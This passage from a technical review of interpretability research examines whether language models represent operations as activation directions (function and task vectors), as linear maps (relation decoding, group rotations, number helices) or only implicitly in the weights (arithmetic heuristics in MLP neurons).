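Here $T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ is its earlier layers and $f$ is its later ones. In an ordinary prompt the two stages are hard to separate, because every layer can use both the examples and the query. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and an arrow. They saved the entire hidden state at the arrow after an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the state at the arrow with the saved one. This kept the real query from affecting the saved state and prevented the later layers from using the examples directly.

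A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected heads, and researchers add it to whatever the model is already computing. A task vector in this experiment is a complete hidden state from one prompt, and it overwrites the state that was there. (Later work often averages task vectors over many prompts, as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes.)

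Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, task vectors kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with ordinary examples. With neither examples nor a task vector, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy. In LLaMA 13B, the task vector for antonyms gave 74% accuracy, compared with 80% for ordinary examples and 19% for neither. Task vectors matched the examples on the past tense, but on the previous letter of the alphabet they reached only 34%, compared with 50% for the examples.

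Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA 7B or a similar model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another, so that the two conflicted.

When the examples showed the task of giving the next letter but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised in 77% of cases. When the examples showed the past tense but the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. The later layers still had access to the examples, but the output mostly matched the vector's task.

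This is good evidence about where the model holds the task, but weaker evidence that the task is a direction. The transplant copies thousands of numbers at once, and it would work equally well if the model encoded the task nonlinearly. Function vectors are better evidence for a direction, because adding the same vector to many different states has the same effect. Hendel and colleagues also found that task vectors extracted from different examples of one task lay closer to each other than to those of other tasks, as one would expect if they shared a direction. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, which would limit how much it can represent.

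### Whether models rely on these heads

Inserting a vector shows that the vector is enough to trigger a task, but a model given examples in its prompt might do the task another way. The main rival explanation involves induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Barack Obama" appears in a text and "Barack" appears again later, an induction head attends to "Obama" and makes it more likely to come next.

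*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It scored every head on both functions and took the top 2% for each. In seven models no head appeared in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the function-vector heads also tended to score higher at induction than about 90–95% of all heads. Earlier studies that disabled induction heads may therefore have disabled some function-vector heads as well.

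To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average across all the tasks, which removes information about whether the task is, say, "antonym" or "plural". In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy on 19 tasks about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, disabling either kind reduced accuracy about equally.

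This makes it much more likely that models use function vectors in ordinary in-context learning, although the disabled heads may also carry other information that depends on the task. Function vectors are probably not the only mechanism, because accuracy in the Pythia models began to improve when induction heads appeared, around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads did not appear until around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly at induction earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function-vector mechanism.

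### Relations as additive updates

Later layers carry out the operation that a function vector specifies. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines the point where the answer appears, applying the unembedding after every layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Given a prompt for the capital of Poland, GPT-2 Medium favoured "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The MLP at layer 19 caused the change by adding a vector to the residual stream.

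Although an MLP's output depends on its input, the vector from a single prompt about Poland also raises the capitals of other countries and of US states in the model's predictions. Merullo and colleagues tested it on text that repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". Nothing in this text suggests capitals. When they replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the vector, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd for countries, and from about 17th to 4th for US states.

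They did the same with a vector from capitalising "brown" and one from putting "abolish" in the past tense. The correct word ranked first in 53.5% of cases for capitalising, 21.3% for capital cities and 7.8% for the past tense. In the most common failure, the vector had no real effect. In GPT-J, only the capitalising vector had a strong effect. The vectors therefore usually push in the right direction, but often not far enough to determine the answer.

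This is evidence for a displacement, because the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" also leads from "China" towards "Beijing". All three relations are one-way, so the argument that rules out a displacement for antonyms does not apply to them. Capitalising fits only if the word starts in lower case, because the same step would also move "Brown", which should stay unchanged. The mechanism also seems specific to facts that the model recalls from training. When the answer was already in the prompt, Merullo and colleagues could remove the MLPs with relatively little loss.

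Function vectors and displacements may act at successive stages. Function vectors work up to about two thirds of the way through a model, roughly where Merullo and colleagues saw the MLPs produce the answer. An attention head might bring the tag "capital" to the last token, and an MLP might respond by adding the displacement from country to capital. This conjecture could hold only for relations that a displacement can represent.

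### Operations in Claude

Evidence from larger commercial models comes from methods that split activations into features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for code functions that add. It activates on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not on the same name when the function multiplies them. It also activates on a function that only calls another function that adds. When the researchers artificially activated the feature on code that contained no addition, the model predicted the result as if the code did add.

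This feature is data in one sense, because it represents what the code does, which is a fact about the text. But when the model has to predict the result of running the code, the feature also indicates which operation the model itself must perform. The intervention suggests that later layers use it this way.

Lindsey and colleagues provide a more direct test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features contributed to the answer. All three prompts activated shared features for "antonym" and for "small", while other features kept track of the language. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

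| Part changed | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym to synonym | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | "Small" to "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | One language to another | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The synonym features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese, so they do not depend on the exact wording. They also do more than favour a class of answers, because synonyms and antonyms of "small" are both words about size. In the paper's account, the antonym features help turn "small" into "large" by influencing later attention and do not contain the answer themselves, which is what one would expect of a tag.

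The experiment covers only one pair of operations, and each swap changes a group of features instead of a single direction. The researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The case in terms of the four meanings

The case for treating operations as directions is strongest for operation tags. In each of a range of simple tasks, one vector selects the operation for many different words, and models seem to depend on the attention heads that supply it. But this extends the linear representation hypothesis only modestly, because the original formulation already covers such features of the prompt.

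Several tasks produced no effective function vector, so the evidence does not show that every operation has a tag. It also does not show that a tag has a meaningful strength, as an ordinary feature does. A review can be more or less positive, but it is unclear what an antonym tag at half strength would mean.

The evidence for displacements is limited to a few one-way relations, and even for those the displacement often fails to determine the answer. These experiments do not test the matrix meaning, because none of them fits a matrix from inputs to outputs.

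Where function vectors work, they count against the weights-only meaning, because the activations then represent the operation, even though the weights still carry it out.

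## The view that operations are linear maps

A function vector selects an operation, which later layers must carry out. On the linear-map view, they do so by something close to matrix multiplication. Data are vectors, an operation is a matrix, and a model finds the capital of France by multiplying its vector for "France" by the matrix that maps countries to capitals. Unlike a fixed displacement, a matrix can handle antonyms, cycles and operations that lose information.

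### Relations and adjectives as matrices

The idea is older than transformers. Paccanaro and Hinton proposed linear relational embedding around 2000. As Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, every person or thing has a vector and every relation $r$ has a matrix, so that a subject $s$ and its object $o$ satisfy

$$o \approx W_r\, s$$

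In a family tree, for example, one matrix for "father" would map each person's vector to their father's vector. Applying the matrix twice would give the paternal grandfather's vector.

In 2010 Baroni and Zamparelli applied a similar idea to phrases. They represented nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices, so that multiplying the vector for "wine" by the matrix for "red" gives a vector for "red wine". A matrix can change each noun differently, which is useful because "red" implies different things about a wine than about a face. Adding a fixed vector for "red" would change every noun in the same way.

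The researchers chose the form of the operations in advance, as with the knowledge-graph models, so whether language models use matrices has to be tested separately.

### Approximating a relation by a matrix

Hernandez and colleagues looked for such maps in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation from $s$ to $o$ is a function $F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. It includes many attention heads and MLP layers and is far from linear.

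Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, however, and its Jacobian describes it there. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes with input coordinate $j$. Near a particular subject $s_0$,

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J\,(s - s_0) = J s + b, \qquad b = F(s_0, c) - J s_0$$

Calculus guarantees this only close to $s_0$. The hypothesis is that one such map also works for other musicians, whose activations may be far away. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $J$ and $b$ over eight examples of a relation to get a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$. Because the model rescales its vectors between layers, $W$ came out too small, so they multiplied it by a number $\beta$ greater than 1 (2.25 in GPT-J):

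$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding, although the map is affine.

They define a map's faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which the map and the model predict the same next token. They tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, counting only facts that the model itself gets right. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects.

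On the company-to-CEO relation, no linear method reached more than 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found the same variation between relations in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The map for country to capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for person to father 7.5%.

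Hernandez and colleagues also tried a fixed displacement from $s$ to $o$. It was less faithful than the affine map in all four kinds of relation they tested: factual, commonsense, linguistic, and social bias. The affine map did poorly when they applied it to the subject's initial embedding. The early layers therefore have to add information about Miles Davis to the activation for his name before a linear map can extract the trumpet from it.

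How well the matrix alone approximates a relation depends on the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) compares the matrix alone with the full affine map, which also adds a constant, in GPT-J. Across 14 relations between forms of a word, the matrix alone was 90% faithful and the affine map 95%. Across other kinds of relation, the figures were 40% and 61%. For the typical colour of a thing, the matrix alone reached 19%, adding only the constant reached 45%, and the affine map reached 70%. So the view fits grammar best, while finding a colour looks more like adding a constant.

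### Editing the subject

A map could match the model's answers without describing anything the model relies on. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose we want the model to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Let $o'$ be the final activation for Cat Stevens, who does play it. Leaving out the factor $\beta$, the map gives $o'$ if we change the subject by

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

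They added $\Delta s$ to the activation at "Miles Davis" and ran the rest of the model as usual. $W$ maps many directions almost to zero, so an exact inverse would make enormous changes along them. They therefore used an approximate inverse that keeps only the stronger directions. They call the share of edits that produce the intended answer "causality".

In the relations examined layer by layer, this edit worked about as well as replacing Miles Davis's whole activation with Cat Stevens's. Writing a vector for "guitar" at the same place worked less well. For almost all relations, causality was higher than faithfulness. The matrix therefore identifies directions in the subject's activation that later layers use to find the instrument.

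But the edit changes only the data, here the musician's attributes. The operation stays the same, since the prompt is still about which instrument the musician plays. The edit therefore shows that the model reads the instrument from roughly the same place as the matrix does, but not that the model contains the matrix.

Another experiment suggests that the map mainly extracts facts already in the subject's activation. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then left a third statement for GPT-J to complete. The model gave the true answer in 2% of cases. Applying the map for the relation to the activation at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer in 54%.

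### Frequent facts

Training data may explain why some relations fit a linear map. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subject and object of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appear together in a model's training text. They studied 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data are public. The correlation between a relation's average count and the causality of its map was 0.82. Counts of the subject or object alone predicted causality less well.

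The maps became reliable once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough in the training data. Average causality exceeded 90% above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Merullo and colleagues had checkpoints from different stages of training for the OLMo models, and found that it mattered little when a relation reached the threshold. A relation that was common enough in the first 41 billion tokens usually had a good map by then.

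Models also recall frequent facts more accurately, so frequency might improve recall in general rather than linearity in particular. Recall and linearity differ for the relation between stars and their constellations, where a star and its constellation appeared together just 21 times on average. OLMo 7B named the correct constellation 84% of the time, but the map's causality was only 44%. The model apparently retrieves many rare facts in a way that a single linear map does not capture. This seriously limits the view, because a model that can answer without a linear map might do so for frequent facts too.

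### Answers longer than one token

Both measures check only the first token of an answer, so they can overstate how good a map is. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 where 91 people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. A map that always predicted "University" would look fairly faithful, even though its prediction didn't depend on the person.

In 2024 Chanin and colleagues extended the method to answers of several tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used their version to study hierarchies, such as Osaka being in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia in Asia. To represent a longer name as an answer, they averaged the activations over all its tokens. They fitted a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and for each of five domains: places, people, organisations,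 organisms and research topics. Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan", and the method assigns a place to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the place's activation. The method combines the two forms of linearity, because the operation is a matrix and each possible answer corresponds to a direction.

To check that the maps generalise, Sakata and colleagues fitted them on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations. Subtracting the true parent's direction and adding another parent's made the model prefer the new parent in 35–67% of cases, depending on the domain.

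Accurate maps did not always yield directions with causal influence. On organisms, the maps for Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models tested, identified the right parent 80% of the time, but editing along the resulting directions worked only 12% of the time. This is a poor result for the view that operations are linear maps.

### Rotations in small networks

Networks small enough to reverse-engineer provide more direct evidence of operations as matrices. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small MLPs and transformers on groups. A group is a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a polygon or the ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two actions $a$ and $b$ and must output their combination $ab$.

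Mathematicians have long studied how to write the elements of a group as matrices so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. For a cycle of $n$ steps, such as the hours on a clock, the matrix for $k$ steps is a rotation:

$$\rho(k) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi k}{n} & -\sin\frac{2\pi k}{n} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{n} & \cos\frac{2\pi k}{n} \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating by $a$ steps and then by $b$ steps is the same as rotating by $a + b$ steps, so $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(a+b)$. A full rotation returns to the starting point, so the addition wraps around automatically. When days are arranged on a circle, $\rho(1)$ maps each day to the next.

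Chughtai and colleagues argue that their networks work in three steps:

1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into the entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The MLP neurons multiply the two matrices to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the unembedding multiplies $\rho(ab)$ by $\rho(c^{-1})$, the matrix that undoes $c$, and adds up the diagonal of the product. This sum is the answer's score.

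The score is highest when $c = ab$, because undoing $c$ then cancels $ab$ exactly. For a cycle, the score equals $2\cos\big(2\pi(a + b - c)/n\big)$, which reaches its maximum of 2 at $c = a + b$.

This account was tested most thoroughly on the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The network could have used 120 dimensions to embed them but used only 17, exactly enough for the 16 entries of a four-by-four matrix and one other number. Removing the directions for the entries of the four-by-four $\rho(ab)$ raised the network's error from almost nothing to worse than guessing. Removing the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ at the same stage made no difference. Replacing the neurons' output with the exact entries of $\rho(ab)$ reduced the error by 70%.

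The network only approximates the matrix multiplication, because a layer of ReLU neurons has no built-in way to multiply two inputs. In the neurons that handle the four-by-four matrices, $\rho(ab)$ accounts for only 11% of the variation, and most of the rest comes from $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately. Networks that started from different random weights also learned different matrices for the same group. Still, Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm for all seven groups they studied.

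In these networks the matrices are activations, so $b$ is both a piece of data and the operation "combine with $b$". But each network performs only one kind of task, so it never has to select between operations such as adding and giving an antonym.

### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition does not wrap around. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by combining the helices of the two numbers. Lee and colleagues list their finding for GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple helix gives each number $a$ three coordinates:

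$$h(a) = \Big(a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{10}\Big)$$

The first coordinate records the size of the number, and the other two place its last digit on a circle, with 36° for each unit. To add 27 and 35, a network could add the first coordinates to get 62. It could also add the angles, 252° and 180°, to get 432°, which is the same as 72°, the angle for the digit 2. If the first coordinate is imprecise, the angle can still determine the last digit.

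On this helix, "add 5" is an affine map that increases the first coordinate by 5 and rotates the other two by 180°. Adding a fixed vector could do only the first part. Lee and colleagues classify the helix as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis because the numbers do not lie along one direction. For the operation, however, the helix is evidence in favor of linearity, because its curved arrangement allows a linear map to update the last digit.

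If both numbers come from the prompt, however, the network also has to construct the rotation. The cosine of the summed angle is

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Each term in the formula multiplies a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$, so the formula is linear in either number's coordinates when the other number is fixed, but not in both together. A matrix can therefore represent "add 5", but adding any two numbers requires a nonlinear step somewhere in the model.

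### Who sees whom

Matrices may also be necessary for representing data, because a plain sum of features cannot express how those features are related. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the activation is the sum of the vectors for "duck" and "capybara", it would be the same with the capybara on top. Adding a vector for "perched on" does not help, because the sum still does not show which animal is on top.

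One solution is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them:

$$r = A x + B y$$

Here $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ the one underneath. Swapping them now gives a different result. A later layer can check whether the duck is on top by taking the dot product of $r$ with $A$ times the duck vector. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations in a high-dimensional space, the transformed vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the two animals interfere little with each other. However, every feature now needs two directions, one for each position.

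Attention heads do something similar. Each has its own matrices, so it can copy "duck" to a later token in a form that marks where it came from. The resemblance is incomplete because a head's matrix has low rank and nothing guarantees that different heads use nearly perpendicular parts of the space. Wattenberg and Viégas also point out that a sparse autoencoder might represent $v$ and $Av$ as unrelated features, and they call such copies echo features. A researcher who steered with one copy could leave the other in place, though this is a conjecture about real models.

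Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested a more specific scheme. It separates content, called a filler, from position, called a role, and gives each its own vector. The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

$$f_2 \otimes r_{\text{1st}} + f_1 \otimes r_{\text{2nd}} + f_7 \otimes r_{\text{3rd}}$$

where $f \otimes r$ is the table of products of every entry of $f$ with every entry of $r$. To recover the second item, one multiplies the sum by a vector whose dot product is 1 with $r_{\text{2nd}}$ and 0 with the other roles, which leaves $f_1$. For a fixed role the table is a linear function of the filler, so each role acts as a matrix, much like $A$ and $B$ above.

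They fitted this formula to recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. When they replaced a network's internal state with the formula's output, the network still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time. They then fitted it to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In models built to turn a whole sentence into one vector, it explained over 90% of the variation in those vectors. In three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it explained over 60% of the variation in the activation at the full stop.

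A sum of unanalysed features such as "actor as subject" and "chef as object" could match these sentences at least as well, so the fit does not establish the filler-role structure. Such a sum would need only 159 vectors: two for each of the 77 occupations and one for each of the five verbs. The formula has the advantage when there are many combinations, since it can predict "chef as subject" from sentences where the chef appears only as the object. Predicting such unseen combinations would be a stronger test than fit alone.

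### Whether the model uses the matrix

The main objection to the linear-map view is that a local approximation describes what a computation does near some inputs, which may be quite different from how the model stores or selects the operation. Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian of $F(s, c)$ with the prompt $c$ held fixed. The words "plays the" in the prompt had already specified the relation, so the matrix can only describe what happens after the model selects it.

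In the small network for "hot" and "cold", the tag $t$ was 0 for repeating a word and 1 for giving its antonym. With $t = 1$, the slope of the output is −2 for a word slightly warmer than "cold" and 0 for one slightly cooler than "hot", so the average is −1. With $t = 0$, the slopes are 0 and 2, and the average is +1. Averaging the Jacobians therefore recovers the correct matrices for antonym and for repetition. But the network has only one set of weights and a tag that changes the slopes, and neither matrix is a separate part of it. So a good linear approximation is compatible with the view that a direction selects the operation.

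In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) replaced the Jacobian with a trained probe and found that how linear a relation is also varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. If a model stored one matrix for "plays the instrument", we would expect paraphrases to matter less. According to Rohweder and colleagues, *All or None* (2024) shows that under suitable conditions a relation is linear either in every model with the same next-token probabilities or in none. Under those conditions, linearity is a property of the model's behaviour rather than an accident of how a network arranges its numbers, but the result does not identify the mechanism behind that behaviour.

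Other experiments test whether each relation has its own matrix. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. A map that encodes a specific operation should fail on other relations. In GPT-J, the maps from occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to a gender were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of about 65% in any combination. The map for occupations did better on characteristics than the map for characteristics did. Maps that lead to a country also worked on each other's subjects, whether those were landmarks or languages. Faithfulness was zero between groups of relations with nothing in common.

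Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a property, such as "the country associated with this", from whatever the subject is. On this reading, the matrix is closer to a probe for data than to an operation. The case of antonyms is less clear. The map for opposites of adjectives also worked for opposites of nouns, and vice versa. We would expect this from a general antonym operation, but it would also happen if the activation for "hot" already contained "cold" as an associated word.

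Rohweder and colleagues also separated the matrix from the constant. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that the two relations always have different answers. They combined the constant for "capital" with the matrix for "largest city", and vice versa. They did the same for 24 athletes with the relations "plays this position" and "plays this sport". The table gives the number of correct answers. The neutral matrix comes from the prompt "is known for", which mentions no relation.

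| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Neutral matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant for "capital", the matrix for "largest city" found as many capitals as the matrix for "capital" did. So the constant, which is a vector, determines which relation the map computes, and the matrix supplies the model's information about the subject. This is nearly the opposite of the linear-map view, and it resembles the split between a tag and the data it applies to. But the relations in each pair are very similar, and a matrix for currencies might not work as well for capitals. This interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the results on word forms, where the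 matrix worked well without a constant.

The neutral matrix also helps to explain why some relations are linear. Rohweder and colleagues used a matrix of this kind to rank the words the model associates with each subject, without any information about the relation. When the model's actual answers for a relation ranked higher, the relation's own map tended to be more faithful. The correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations in OLMo 3 and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. The model associates "France" with "Paris" whatever the question, but it rarely associates a person's name with their father's. This would fit the finding about frequency, because the model is likely to associate words that often appear together.

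Arithmetic is the exception that best supports matrices for operations. Christ and colleagues trained a compact model that takes a vector $v$ for a relation and turns it into a matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k T_{ijk}\, v_k$$

The numbers $T_{ijk}$ are the same for all relations, so only $v$ distinguishes one from another. For ordinary relations, this method produced good matrices for new relations only if those relations were nearly the same as ones in training. For arithmetic operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", its matrices for operations not in training gave the right answer 96% of the time. A property of the subject cannot explain this result, because 13 must give 19 under "plus 6" and 10 under "minus 3".

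The formula also shows how an operation could be both a direction and a matrix. A vector in the activations would select the matrix, and fixed weights would then apply it. However, Christ and colleagues trained $T$ outside the language model, on correct answers. Their result shows that GPT-J's vectors for numbers and operations are orderly enough for this scheme to work, but GPT-J may add in another way.

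## The view that operations lie in the weights

A function vector has no effect unless later layers respond to it, and a matrix fitted to a relation only summarises what those layers do. On this third view, an operation is what the weights do to the activations, and nothing in the activations has to represent it. Researchers who search the activations for an operation would therefore probably find something else, such as a signal to perform it, its inputs or its result.

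### Rules that no part of a system states

Lewis Smith makes the philosophical case for this view in the 2024 essay where he distinguished the weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis. He draws on Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation*, which argues against the assumption that computation requires representation. A representation is explicit if some part of the system stands for the thing represented, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a number. It is tacit if the system is disposed to behave in the right way and this disposition does not break down into stated rules.

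Some knowledge has to be tacit, because not every stated rule can come with another rule for applying it. A chess player who pictures the board still has to work out where the knight can go, so picturing it does not end the regress.

Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the higher expected value. The program must have a variable for its choice but may not have one for the reason. Language models have no such built-in search, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find one in their weights. The example shows only that a system can make good decisions without explicitly representing what makes them good.

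Smith similarly argues that saying a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" only postpones the explanation, because a feature that detects Arabic letters and one that responds to Arabic grammar would depend on very different computations.

In a later review of the essay, Smith judged that its general argument was correct and that he should have been more confident. He wrote that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to any version in which each feature also has one meaning that people can understand. The regress is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, one can then ask how the feature understands it. He finds it more defensible to claim that directions are the model's internal format, whatever they mean, but he is sceptical of that too.

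The regress argument does not show which operations are tacit, and this is hard to test on a real model. One reader of the essay pointed out that current methods may not be able to tell a model that has no feature for something from one whose feature people cannot interpret. Arithmetic is a better test case, because we know exactly what the operation is and can look for where the answer first appears.

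### Where the answer to a sum appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for that place in GPT-J. They gave it two questions that differed only in their numbers, such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and "How much is 40 plus 12?". They then copied the output of one attention or MLP layer, at one token, from the first run into the second, and measured how far the prediction moved from the second answer $r'$ towards the first answer $r$:

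$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

Here $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ is the probability after it. The effect was largest in the first MLP layer at the two numbers and, at the last token, in attention layers 11–18 and the MLP layers around layer 20.

A late MLP could have a large effect because it carries the two numbers or because it carries their sum. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. When the answers differed, the MLPs in the second half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs at all token positions. When the answers were the same, their share fell to 4.4%. The effect of the most influential attention layers hardly changed. It seems that attention brings the numbers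 to the last token, where the MLPs turn them into the result. Pythia 2.8B and two versions of LLaMA 7B gave similar results.

These MLPs do more than produce numbers. Their share was only 8.7% when GPT-J just had to repeat a number from the prompt. Their role can also grow with training. On problems with three numbers, the share of the late MLPs in Pythia 2.8B rose from 13.5% before fine-tuning to 24.7% after it, when the model answered about 40% of the problems correctly.

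This is good evidence that the weights of the late MLPs do the arithmetic. But Stolfo and colleagues also kept the numbers fixed and changed the operator, for example from a sum to a product. The effect again appeared in the attention and MLP layers at the last token, so the activations there carry information about the operation. That information might be a tag for addition or just a copy of the word "plus".

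### Neurons that apply narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B to find out how MLPs do arithmetic, not just which MLPs do it. Using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", they first found a circuit (a subset of the model's parts) that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. It contained most of the MLP layers but very few attention heads. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last token and from layer 16 onwards. In those layers, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers.

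Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as being even, and often pass this information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these rules a heuristic and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

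Several rough rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose that one neuron boosts results between 150 and 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 meets all three conditions. The first neuron has to subtract roughly and the other two work with remainders, so no single part of the network does the whole subtraction.

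For each of the four operators, an automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The researchers then set all the neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts to which the heuristic applied, and usually fell less on other prompts. One would expect this partial damage if several heuristics support each answer. Removing neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero at every training checkpoint tested, starting at step 23,000 of 143,000.

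The bag of heuristics also suggests why models make mistakes. On prompts the model got wrong, the neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support than on prompts it got right, even though more heuristics applied on average.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers defined the types after looking at the neurons, and a broad enough list of types could cover almost any neuron. Their models also use a single token for each number up to some limit, so a model that processes one digit at a time might add differently.

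The heuristics could also depend on a more regular structure. If a model places numbers on a helix, neurons that respond to ranges and remainders may be taking its coordinates as input. Goodfire's addition module in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B works for months as well as numbers, which is harder to explain if each neuron has memorised a separate pattern in numerals.

These results are evidence against the idea that a single direction or matrix carries out subtraction. The activations must still contain information about which operator is in the prompt, as well as the numbers, because roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are not important for the others.

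In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) later examined what the late layers add to the activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and trained probes at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the result. In the last few layers, a probe that chose among ten classes and one that read the digit as an angle on a circle were both about 92% accurate. A linear regression, which works only if the digits from 0 to 9 lie in order along one direction, failed. Probes could also recover the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, although the model got about half of these sums wrong.

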